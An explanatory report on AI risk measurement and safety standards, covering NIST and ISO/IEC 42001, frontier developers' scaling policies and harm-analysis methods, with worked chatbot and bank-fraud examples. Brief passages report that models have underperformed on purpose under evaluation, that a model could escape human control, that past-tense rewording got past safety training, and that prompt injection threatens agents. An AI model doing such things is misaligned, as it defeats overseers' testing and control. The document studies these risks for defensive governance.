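# How companies should measure AI risks and set safety standards

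## What AI risk measurement and safety standards are

AI risk measurement means finding out what harm an artificial intelligence system could cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. An AI safety standard is a written rule that limits how much of this risk a company may accept and sets out the precautions it must take. Without a standard, a company can explain away any result it dislikes, and nobody can check whether it meets a standard unless the risk is measured.

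Engineers and insurers measured risks and set safety standards long before AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. The AI versions mostly date from 2023 or later and are still unsettled. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped guide, found only limited evidence on how well these practices work in the real world.

### The basic terms, on a customer-service chatbot

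For safety purposes, risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, over a stated period. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses nearly this definition, and so does the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. ISO 31000, a general management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes lost revenue and even unexpected gains. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) borrows that standard's list of steps but uses the narrower, harm-based definition of risk. A company that works with the broad definition can put a missed sales target and an injured customer in the same category.

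Suppose a retailer uses a chatbot to answer questions about orders and returns, and it handles 100,000 conversations a month. (All figures here are hypothetical.) A customer asks how long she has to return a coat. The chatbot invents a 60-day window, she misses the real deadline because she relied on it, and the retailer has to pay. A step-by-step account like this is called a harm scenario, or a threat model in many company documents. If this happens in one out of 500 conversations and costs the retailer $40 each time, the risk is 200 cases and $8,000 a month.

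A safeguard is anything that makes the harm rarer or milder. Here it could be a second program that compares every answer about returns with the written policy and blocks those that contradict it. If it catches 90% of the bad answers, the remaining 20 cases and $800 a month are the residual risk. Whether $800 is acceptable depends on the retailer's risk tolerance, the level of risk it has decided to accept. The chatbot can stay up if the tolerance is $1,000 a month, but at $500 it needs another safeguard or a narrower job. NIST deliberately prescribes no figure and leaves tolerance to the law, industry custom and the organisation itself.

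The $800 also covers only the retailer's share of the loss. Customers who believed the chatbot and never complained bear losses that don't appear in the retailer's accounts, which is one reason to tell users about the residual risk in writing.

Small changes to the product can greatly change the scenario. If the retailer lets the chatbot issue refunds, a wrong answer can lead to a wrong payment, and fraudsters have a reason to target it. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* that risk now emerges from the combination of models, tools and surroundings as well as from single outputs. Companies should therefore assess the whole system, because a score for the model alone covers only part of it.

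### What changes with a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same terms apply to it, but the worst potential harms are far greater. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, focused its first safety policy on catastrophes that a model directly causes and that could not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In a typical scenario, a person with basic scientific training uses the model to obtain and release a biological weapon.

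The retailer could estimate its error rate from a few weeks of chat logs, but no such log exists for the weapon scenario, so its expected loss is much harder to estimate. For a catastrophe that would cost $200 billion, the expected loss is $200,000 a year if the annual probability is one in a million, $20 million if it is one in 10,000, and $2 billion if it is one in a hundred. If experts cannot agree which of these probabilities is nearest the truth, multiplying likelihood by severity does little to show how large the risk is.

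Developers have mostly responded by measuring what the model can do, which is easier to measure. They run evaluations (structured tests of a model's abilities or tendencies) and look for uplift, the increase in a person's success at a task with the model's help. They then set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability is only a proxy for risk. It shows that a harm is possible but leaves out much of what determines whether the harm will happen, such as how many people want to attempt it. This seems right, and it is a real weakness, though it is hard to see what else developers could have measured first.

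Anthropic's phrase "wouldn't have occurred without it" requires an estimate of marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what other systems and tools already create. The estimate depends on what the system is compared with. Anthropic compared its models with search engines and textbooks, and expressly excluded other companies' language models to avoid a "race to the bottom". OpenAI's policy uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for biological and chemical threats, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a research group that works on testing AI models. If developers instead compare their models with their competitors' latest ones, each can report a tiny addition while the total risk keeps rising.

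Taking the product offline also does less to reduce the risk from a dangerous frontier model than from a retailer's chatbot, because the model remains as a file on a server. Anthropic listed "containment risks" that come from merely possessing such a model: a thief could copy the file, or the model could escape human control during internal use. The people exposed to a pandemic are mostly not customers and never agreed to the risk, so it is unclear who is entitled to decide how much risk is tolerable. In its March 2025 edition, METR noted that there is no consensus on what an "acceptable level" of risk is.

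### Four kinds of rule, and whom each one binds

People use the phrase "safety standard" for documents of very different force. A company that claims to meet "AI safety standards" could have any of these in mind:

| Kind | What it contains | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement method | A procedure that produces a result | A trial of whether novices do better at a laboratory task with a model's help | Nobody |
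| Company's own standard | Thresholds, safeguards and conditions for release | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company that wrote it |
| Outside standard | A process or technical specification from a body such as NIST or ISO | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Organisations that adopt it or accept it in a contract |
| Law | Duties that a public authority can enforce | The EU AI Act; California's Senate Bill 53 | Everyone within its scope |

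Measuring a risk doesn't determine how much of it is acceptable. If 40% of novices in a trial succeed with the model and 25% succeed without it, someone still has to decide whether an increase of 15 percentage points is too much. Companies decide this in their own standards, which are weak because the companies can rewrite them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described its policy as protocols "we are unilaterally adopting". A company can bind itself to some degree. Anthropic made the policy a formal directive of its board, as its chief executive explained in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), but a board directive doesn't give outsiders the right to enforce the policy.

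Companies cannot quietly rewrite outside standards, but they do not have to adopt them either. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, for example, is explicitly voluntary. Outside standards also mostly describe how an organisation should run its risk process, and standards bodies wrote most of the AI-specific ones for narrower systems, before general-purpose models arrived. According to Bengio and colleagues, company frameworks do not fully align with international risk management standards, so following one does not show that a company follows the other.

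The distinction between company policy and law has started to become less clear as legislators borrow from companies' own safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its own framework. The company still chooses much of the content, but it can now break the law by breaking its own rules. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice combines voluntary and legal commitments differently. Companies may choose to sign it as a way of meeting duties that the AI Act imposes whether or not they sign.

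### Developers and deployers

A developer trains an AI model. A deployer puts a model, often someone else's, into a product or process. In the example, the retailer is a deployer, and the company that trained the chatbot's model is the developer. The AI Act uses slightly different categories. Its term "provider" includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, so a retailer that builds its own chatbot on a bought-in model may count as a provider of that system even if it trained no model.

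The developer and the retailer see different parts of the risk. A developer can inspect the training data, test the model with its safeguards removed, and compare versions during training. Usually only the developer can find out whether a closed model could help with a weapon if its refusals failed. But the developer usually cannot see how customers will use the model, what other software they will connect to it, or how badly a mistake will affect them. The retailer can measure all of that for its own business, including its customers' questions, error rate, complaints and refunds. It probably cannot assess the model's most dangerous abilities, so it must rely on what the developer discloses. NIST adds that the developer may not disclose how it measured risk, and that the developer's measures may not match the deployer's.

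Some harms fall between the two. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models were given extra training to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on standard benchmarks as more reliable versions. A retailer that tunes a model to sound friendlier could do the same damage without noticing. The developer tested the model before the change, and rerunning the public benchmarks would not reveal the problem. Only a test of the finished product, on the kind of question its customers ask, has much chance of catching it.

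Large firms often play both roles. Ziosi and colleagues cite Microsoft and Google as examples, and find no standard way to list which components a product depends on or who is responsible for the connections between them.

### From voluntary rules to law, 2023 to 2026

NIST published its framework in 2023, after 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations. It was for any company using AI and had no special rules for frontier models. Rules for those models came from the industry. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, promised to pause training or delay release whenever the company's safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The idea came from the group now called METR, which described it a week later in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) and said it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Amodei made a similar point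 that November, presenting the policy as a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Zhipu.ai signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. It also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and to continue developing or deploying a model only if residual risk would stay below them. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy the model at all. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations made a looser promise to work on shared thresholds.

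The companies partly kept the promise. Four more firms joined, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve published policies. Nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development, so several companies had published a framework without the hardest of the Seoul commitments.

Law began to catch up in 2025, when the EU published its Code of Practice and California passed Senate Bill 53. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that company frameworks now carry more weight because legislation uses them as a point of reference. Governments' own capacity has grown unevenly. Using data up to August 2026, Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they examined had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance.

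### Why AI is harder to assess than a bridge or a drug

No test plan covers everything people will try with a general-purpose model, which may draft refund emails and give medical advice on the same day. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training. Bridges and drugs have more predictable uses. Engineers know roughly what traffic a bridge will carry and can calculate the stress on each part, and a drug company tests a fixed molecule, at a stated dose, on people with a particular illness.

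Developers also replace or update AI models within months, whereas a drug is still the same molecule ten years after it passes its trials. Developers cannot reliably predict which skills a new model will have. Amodei compared the situation to a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of gaining a dangerous power, such as firing a rocket boost.

AI risk is also hard to estimate because there have been few accidents to learn from. US aviation rules, as quoted by Ziosi and colleagues, can require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Regulators can set that limit because engineers have ways to estimate such rates, but nobody has a way to do this for AI catastrophes. Qiao and colleagues judge that the conditions that could trigger one are not understood well enough. Smaller failures could supply some of the missing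 evidence, but fewer than 30% of the countries they studied had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Some users search a model for wording that defeats its safeguards, so a failure rate from ordinary use can badly understate what a determined attacker will achieve. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their true ability when under evaluation. A clean result may therefore mean that the model is safe or that the test was poor. NIST says more generally that failure to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

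### The order of the work

Risk management standards divide the work into broadly similar stages, which Ziosi and colleagues list as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A company first picks a general management standard to organise the effort. It then lists the harms its system could do, writes a scenario for each, and decides how much risk it will accept. It should set this tolerance before it sees any test results, since a tolerance chosen afterwards tends to be just above whatever the tests found. Next it tests the model and the product, estimates likelihood and severity from the evidence, and writes down which results will trigger which safeguards. Someone with the authority to block the release then decides whether it goes ahead and records the reasons, and independent reviewers check the assessment. After release the company watches for failures and responds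 to them. It must meet legal requirements at every stage. The company repeats the process when the system changes. For example, when the retailer gives its chatbot the power to issue refunds, it goes back to the list of harms.

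## Choosing a general management standard: NIST and ISO

A company that wants to manage AI risk systematically usually starts from either NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The latter is an international standard for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The two documents overlap a good deal, and a company can use both. The main practical difference is that an outside auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, while NIST runs no certification scheme. NIST's framework is also free, whereas ISO sells its standards.

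Both documents are abstract, so an example helps. Suppose a firm that installs and repairs home heating has put a language model, bought from a supplier, on its website to answer questions about bookings, warranties and faults. This makes the firm a deployer.

### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and breaks these down into 72 outcomes. Each outcome briefly describes a result to achieve, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." The company decides how to achieve it. A company may also select the outcomes that suit its resources, as NIST does not intend them as a checklist.

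Govern concerns the whole organisation. The company keeps an inventory of its AI systems, trains the people who run them and makes executives responsible for decisions about risk. It also plans for failures in systems it buys. At the heating firm, the head of customer service might be responsible for decisions about the assistant's risks, and the firm would have a plan for outages at the model's developer.

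In the map function, the company describes the system and its surroundings, including its purpose, its users, the limits of its knowledge and how far people will rely on its answers. It lists the possible harms, including non-financial ones, using methods described in the next section, and estimates the likelihood and size of each. NIST expects the company to make a first decision at this point on whether to build or buy the system at all. The heating firm might decide that the assistant can explain warranty terms but must pass any message about a smell of gas to a person.

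The Measure function calls for testing the system under conditions like those of real use, starting with the most serious risks. The company should write down the risks it cannot measure and include people who did not build the system in the assessment. The most demanding outcome requires the company to show that the system's residual risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance" and that the system can fail safely outside the limits of its knowledge. The assistant could fail safely just by saying that it has no answer and giving a phone number. NIST also warns that companies can oversimplify or game their measurements. For instance, if the firm judges the assistant by the share of chats it closes without a human, that share can rise because customers give up.

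In the "manage" function, the company decides whether to go ahead and what to do about each risk. It can reduce the risk, transfer it (through insurance, say), avoid it by dropping the feature, or accept it. It should also consider whether something other than AI would do the job. Someone must be able to switch the system off. After release, the company tracks errors and tells the people affected.

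Documenting 72 outcomes for a tool that summarises meetings would waste time, and NIST accepts that low-risk uses can get less attention. Mills, Bickford and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model*, propose sorting uses into four tiers. Common low-risk tools go ahead without waiting for approval. Familiar uses with proven safeguards get a quick review, high-risk or novel ones get a thorough one, and the company prohibits the rest. Extending an approved customer-service chatbot to a new product line would get a quick review. Their example of a prohibited use is an agent that runs on a newly adopted model, uses outside data, and can change customers' account settings or start transactions without human approval. They suggest that at least 75% of requests could go through the first tier. That figure is a guess by consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), but the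 sorting itself seems sensible, because a company that reviews every use equally will probably review the dangerous ones badly.

NIST is now revising version 1.0 of the framework. According to a notice later added to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The current text has a category on workforce diversity, so some of the numbering may change. A company that cites outcomes by number should record which version it used. In April 2026 NIST also released a concept note for a version for operators of critical infrastructure.

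### The generative AI profile

NIST calls an adaptation of the framework to a particular setting or technology a "profile". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the profile for generative AI, describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including help with weapons and breaches of privacy and copyright. The risk that matters most to the heating firm is "confabulation", NIST's word for false content that a model presents with confidence. Another is the risk from components bought from other companies, whose origin and quality the buyer often cannot trace.

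Most of the profile is a table of suggested actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. Some of them come closer to a safety limit than anything in the main framework: setting minimum thresholds for performance, checking them before approving a release, and having a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk. The profile still leaves each company to choose its own thresholds.

The profile is also dated. NIST limited it to risks with evidence at the time and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. On biological weapons, it relied on studies in which language models gave minimal help beyond a search engine. Those studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so a frontier developer should not rely on them now. The suggested actions are also uneven, because the working group behind them concentrated on governance, tracing AI-generated content, testing before release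 and disclosing incidents.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its companions

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 (ISO, 2023). It is stricter than NIST's framework because a company must meet all of its requirements to conform. The company must first define which activities and AI systems its management system will cover. Top management then adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The company assesses its AI risks, decides how to treat them, and separately assesses how each system could affect individuals, groups and society. Afterwards it monitors the results, audits itself, reports to management and corrects problems.

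An annex to ISO 42001 lists controls, ISO's word for safeguards and other measures that change a risk. Advisera's *What is ISO 42001?*, a vendor's guide, counts 38 of them. In a document called a statement of applicability, the company justifies each control it includes or leaves out, and it can add its own. A company that already follows ISO 9001 on quality or ISO 27001 on information security will find much of this familiar, because the standards share a structure.

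ISO/IEC 42001 contains little on how to do any of this well, and its introduction states that it "avoids specific guidance on management processes". Two companion standards provide some of that guidance. ISO/IEC 23894 covers AI risk management and can help a company design the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. ISO/IEC 42005, released in May 2025 (ISO, 2025), covers the impact assessment, including when to carry one out, how to document it and, as IEC (2025) notes, how to fit it into the company's wider risk management. Neither leads to a certificate, and DataGuard's *ISO 42001*, another vendor's guide, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the only standard in the family that a company can certify against.

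| Document | Current version | Status | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 1.0, January 2023 | Under revision | Voluntary framework for any organisation |
| NIST generative AI profile | July 2024 | Current edition | Risks and suggested actions for generative AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | First edition, December 2023 | In force | Requirements for a management system; certifiable |
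| ISO/IEC 23894 | First edition, 2023 | In force | Guidance on AI risk management |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | First edition, May 2025 | In force | Guidance on impact assessment |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | First edition, July 2025 | In force | Rules for the bodies that certify companies |

European standards bodies have also adopted the 2023 text of ISO/IEC 42001. iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) lists a Slovenian national edition from May 2026.

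### What a certificate attests

A certificate shows that an outside auditor examined the company's management system and found that it met the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* states that the audit assesses the management system, so the auditor does not certify that the heating firm's assistant gives correct answers or that its error rate is below any particular figure.

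ISO/IEC 42006, the international standard for auditors who certify companies' AI management systems, was published only in July 2025. It covers auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, how much time an audit should take, follow-up checks, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate (ISO, 2025). Certificates issued before then may be sound, but the auditors had no AI-specific international rules to follow. When the AI video company Synthesia looked for a certifier before the standard came out, its security manager recalled that "no firms were yet accredited", according to a case study by A-LIGN, the audit firm it chose. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) still called this "a new certification market".

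A customer who is shown a certificate should ask what it covers, because a large company can certify one division and leave out the product the customer is buying. The statement of applicability is also worth requesting, since it records which controls the company decided it didn't need. The certificate doesn't prove legal compliance either. BSI, the British standards body, sells certification and acknowledges that the standard "does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation".

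### A process without a safe level of risk

The main limit of both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 is that the company sets its own risk tolerance. The heating firm could decide to tolerate losses of $10,000 a month from wrong answers, or of $500. It could satisfy either standard with either figure, as long as it documents the decision, follows its own procedure and breaks no law.

There is a good case for leaving out a numerical limit. ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations of any size and type, and no single error rate would make sense for both a meeting summariser and a system that helps doctors choose treatments. NIST also says that tolerances will change as systems, policies and norms do, so a figure from 2023 might already be useless. A process lasts longer, and it produces the inventory, named decision-makers and written reasons that a company would need to enforce a numerical limit.

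A certified company can still ship a harmful system. It might set its risk tolerance too high, leave the system out of scope, or justify excluding an inconvenient control. Even a company acting in good faith might install a safeguard that doesn't work. ISO notes in its definition of a control that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". NIST goes a little further than pure process. Where severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, it wants development and deployment to stop until the company can manage the risk sufficiently. But the company still judges what "sufficiently" means.

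*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) argues that this freedom leads companies to score their risks too low. In a typical assessment, staff rate each risk's likelihood and impact, mostly by intuition. A high score can delay the launch or cost money, so teams have a reason to score low, and people tend to be optimistic anyway. The paper proposes replacing the overall guess with 64 observable factors, such as whether anyone has tested for bias and how often the input data changes. That should make a low score harder to fake, although someone still has to choose and weight the factors.

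Murphy and Matthews's examples of failure include Zillow, which lost $304 million when its algorithm kept overvaluing houses, and Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in an hour because of a faulty trading algorithm. They say that the companies in such cases were following standard risk assessment practices. But both losses happened before either AI standard existed, so they show little about whether these standards work.

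There appears to be no published study showing that companies that adopt the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 go on to cause fewer or milder harms than similar companies that don't. Case studies like Synthesia's come from firms that sell certification, and reliable figures on how many companies use either standard are scarce. NIST left the evaluation of its framework's effectiveness to future work and encouraged users to check for themselves whether it had helped. The standards are still worth adopting, mainly because the later steps are hard to carry out without the records and responsibilities they create. After adopting one, a company still has to decide how safe its product needs to be.

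### A deployer's worked example

Suppose the heating firm's assistant answers 50,000 messages a month and gets 0.4% of them, or 200, wrong. (All figures in this example are invented.) Most of the wrong answers do no damage because the customer notices the error or nothing depends on the answer. But 10% of them, or 20 a month, cause a loss averaging $300. Typically the assistant tells a customer that the warranty doesn't cover a repair when it does, and the customer pays. The expected loss is 20 × $300 = $6,000 a month.

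The firm considers a safeguard. Software would flag 2,500 risky-looking messages a month, and an employee would check each answer before it goes out, at $2 a message. The checks would cost $5,000 a month and prevent 80% of the loss, or $4,800.

| Per month | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from wrong answers | $6,000 | $1,200 |
| Cost of review | $0 | $5,000 |
| Total | $6,000 | $6,200 |

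The firm would pay about $312 to prevent each $300 loss. A manager looking only at the bottom row would reject the review because it would cost $200 more than it saved.

That margin is much smaller than the uncertainty in the figures. If the firm estimated the 0.4% rate from four errors in a sample of 1,000 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1%, which would put the monthly loss between $1,500 and $15,000. The $5,000 review breaks even at an error rate of about 0.42%, and at 1% it would prevent $12,000 of losses.

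A larger sample would narrow the range but would probably still miss rare, severe harms. For example, the assistant might tell a customer to ignore a carbon monoxide alarm once in 10 million messages, at a cost of $2 million. At 50,000 messages a month, this would happen about once in 17 years. The firm would have a 94% chance of seeing no cases in its first year, with no sign of the danger in its logs. Yet this risk adds $10,000 a month to the expected loss, more than all the warranty mistakes together. Similarly, Knight Capital could have learned little from its ordinary trading days about how much it could lose in an hour.

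An average error rate also doesn't show who bears the loss. Suppose 10% of the messages are in Spanish, and half of the wrong answers are replies to them. The error rate is then 2% for Spanish speakers and about 0.2% for everyone else, although the overall rate is still 0.4%. A $300 repair bill that is a nuisance to one household can leave another without heating for weeks. NIST points out that a system can also harm people who don't use it. Carbon monoxide, for example, can reach a user's neighbours.

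As with the retailer's chatbot, the firm's accounts leave out what customers lose. If customers bear $250 of each $300 loss, the accounts show only $1,000 a month, and paying $5,000 for reviewers looks wasteful. The firm's legal duties don't depend on this arithmetic. If the law or the contract entitles a customer to a free repair, the firm owes it whatever the review would have cost.

Putting the loss in dollars is still useful, because it lets executives compare the assistant with the firm's other risks. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance on assessing how technology risks in general affect an organisation's mission and reputation as well as its finances. The firm can also use the calculation to improve the safeguard. Suppose 500 of the flagged messages concern warranty refusals or safety, and reviewing them accounts for $4,000 of the $4,800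 saved. Checking only those would cost $1,000 a month, while checking the other 2,000 costs $4,000 and prevents $800 of losses. The firm could reasonably stop checking those 2,000, once it has made sure that they are not mostly the Spanish messages.

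## Listing the harms and describing how each could happen

The heating firm could put a price on wrong warranty answers because somebody there had thought of them, but its calculation would have counted any overlooked harm as zero. A company therefore needs to list the possible harms before it estimates anything, and to describe each one in enough detail that people can test for it and guard against it.

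### Building the list

The easiest way to start is with an existing list. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes a public database of 1,725 AI risks from 74 earlier lists and frameworks. The database classifies them by cause (whether a person or an AI brings about the harm, on purpose or not, before or after release) and by subject, from discrimination to weapons. Many entries overlap, and there are too many for a bank to read in full, but they are grouped into 24 subdomains, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. A small team could go through the subdomains in an afternoon, asking whether the bank's product could cause each kind of harm.

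*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) would let a developer drop a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and the developer writes down its reasons. This rule is demanding because a developer could not leave out a risk just because the evidence about it is thin.

Incident records show what has already gone wrong. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that these favour events that attract publicity over the most likely or most severe ones. The records are also often vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts where participants noted that a record may confirm an incident without identifying which AI tool or ability contributed. A bank can probably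 learn more from its own fraud complaints than from any public database.

Expert workshops can identify harms that no one has recorded yet. In one common format, a facilitator takes a normal operation and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to it. If the operation is "the assistant checks the customer's identity", the group asks what happens when the assistant skips the check or asks for fewer details than it should. Fraud investigators and call-centre staff should attend, since they know things the software team doesn't.

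The last source is open-ended red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm without a fixed list of categories. Campos and colleagues give the example of a developer who assumes that a model can help with biological weapons only through knowledge from its training. Testers might find that a model that can read very long documents could also help by using papers the user supplies, and the developer would then have to revise its assessment.

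These approaches tend to begin with familiar disasters. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) begins instead with the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge and its "affordances", meaning what its connections and permissions allow it to do. Analysts then ask what harm could follow if the system is good at something, or if it is bad at it. For example, a bank's assistant could do harm by being too good at persuading people to take out loans, or by failing to recognise an impostor. Ziosi and colleagues found that frontier developers' frameworks treat affordances less systematically than capabilities, so those developers could benefit from making more use of this method.

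### Writing a harm scenario

An entry that just reads "fraud" is too vague to test. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a scenario name the source of danger, the conditions that must already hold, the steps in causal order, the points where a safeguard could work or fail, and the final harm. For deliberate misuse, the scenario should also name the actor and the actor's access to the model.

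Suppose a bank wants to know how much language models add to the fraud that its customers suffer. The actor is a small criminal group that has bought a leaked list of the bank's customers and doesn't write their language well. Its access is an ordinary paid account with a chatbot. The group poses as the bank's fraud department, obtains login details and a one-time passcode, and empties the account. The table follows 100,000 messages. (All the figures are invented.)

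| Step | How the model helps | Safeguard | Success without the model | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message reaches the customer | Writes fluent, varied text | The developer's refusals and account bans; spam filters | 20% | 30% |
| The customer gives login details | Tailors the message | The bank's warnings to customers | 0.5% | 1% |
| The customer gives the passcode | Keeps up a convincing conversation | A warning in the passcode message | 20% | 40% |
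| The group moves the money | No help | A check on payments from unfamiliar devices | 25% | 25% |

Without the model, 20,000 messages arrive, 100 customers give their login details, 20 give the passcode and 5 lose money. With the model, 30 lose money. At $4,000 per victim, the model increases the total loss by $100,000, from $20,000 to $120,000.

Writing out the steps also shows where a safeguard would do the most good. If the bank improves its payment check so that it misses 10% of fraudulent transfers instead of 25%, the number of victims falls from 30 to 12 and the loss falls to $48,000. The check works whichever model the criminals use, whereas a developer's refusals only affect its own model.

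The percentages in the table are less independent than they appear. Touzet and colleagues point out that phishers learn from their failures, so their hundredth attempt is better than their first. Jackson and colleagues add that a model's abilities tend to improve together. A bank that underestimates how well the model writes has probably also underestimated how well it converses, and the two errors compound.

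### Four engineering methods

Engineers have several established ways to find and organise scenarios. The oldest of the four discussed here, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), dates from a US military procedure of 1949. Analysts list each part or step of a system and ask how and why it could fail, what the effect would be, and who would notice. They then score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores to get a "risk priority number". For example, the possibility that the bank's assistant accepts an impostor might score 8, 3 and 7, which gives 168.

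The product of the three scores looks more precise than it is. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) acknowledges that the scores are subjective because reliable data is often missing. Multiplying them can also rank a nuisance above a catastrophe. A catastrophe that scores 10, 2 and 2 gets 40, while a nuisance that scores 2, 5 and 5 gets 50.

FMEA covers a process thoroughly, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends it to AI-specific failures such as changes in the documents a model retrieves or miscommunication between AI agents. But it examines one part at a time, and the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) concludes that it cannot detect complex failures of the system as a whole. FMEA also has trouble with misuse, which can cause harm without any failure in the system. In the fraud scenario, the chatbot writes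 a clear, polite message, exactly as the user asked.

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backward to its causes. The group can take the money only if it has both the login details and the passcode, and the payment check misses the transfer. It can get the login details through either a fake message or malware. The tree shows the smallest combinations of events that would cause the harm, and where one extra safeguard would block several routes. Nuclear engineers have used fault trees since the 1970s to estimate the chance of a reactor accident. The method assumes that analysts can name the possible failures in advance. Jackson and colleagues consider that assumption a poor fit for language models, because the models' reasoning is opaque and their wrong answers can look right. Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree for AI-generated disinformation that destabilises an election, but only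 as an illustration.

Bow-tie diagrams put the critical event in the middle, here "a criminal gets into a customer's account". Causes go on the left with the safeguards that prevent them, and consequences go on the right with the safeguards that limit the damage. The bank can easily see if it has spent everything on prevention and has no quick way to freeze an account.

In *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), 35 IBM developers used bow-ties to analyse risks in their AI agents, which are products that take actions with software tools. One agent handled bank transactions, and its developer wanted to protect "every step" from prompt injection, which is malicious instructions in the text that an agent reads. Fourteen of the developers had added checks on their agents' actions, and others required human approval or restricted the agents' tools. Many of these controls made the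 agents less useful, and the developers lacked reliable ways to find out whether the controls worked. A bow-tie doesn't show this either, because a useless safeguard looks the same as a good one on the diagram. A bow-tie also needs an identifiable event at its centre, and there may not be one if the bank's staff slowly stop double-checking the assistant's decisions over two years.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) suits that kind of problem best of the four. Analysts diagram who or what controls each part of the system, including managers and other staff, and what information comes back to them. For every control action, they ask whether harm could follow if someone fails to take it, takes it when they shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. At the bank, a fraud analyst might be right to freeze an account but do it two days late because the alert sat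 in a weekend queue, so the customer would lose the money even though every component worked.

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest published comparison of FMEA and STPA on an AI product. The researchers interviewed 8 industry experts, ran workshops with 15 artists, and applied both methods to three stages of a text-to-image product. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours per stage, and together the analyses identified more than 50 possible failures and hazards. Both methods showed that a filter for non-English text might delete new English words used by particular social groups, so that the product would serve those groups badly. STPA also showed that the responsible-AI team might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late, which the FMEA missed because it covered only the filters. These were demonstrations, and nobody checked whether the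 predicted failures later occurred.

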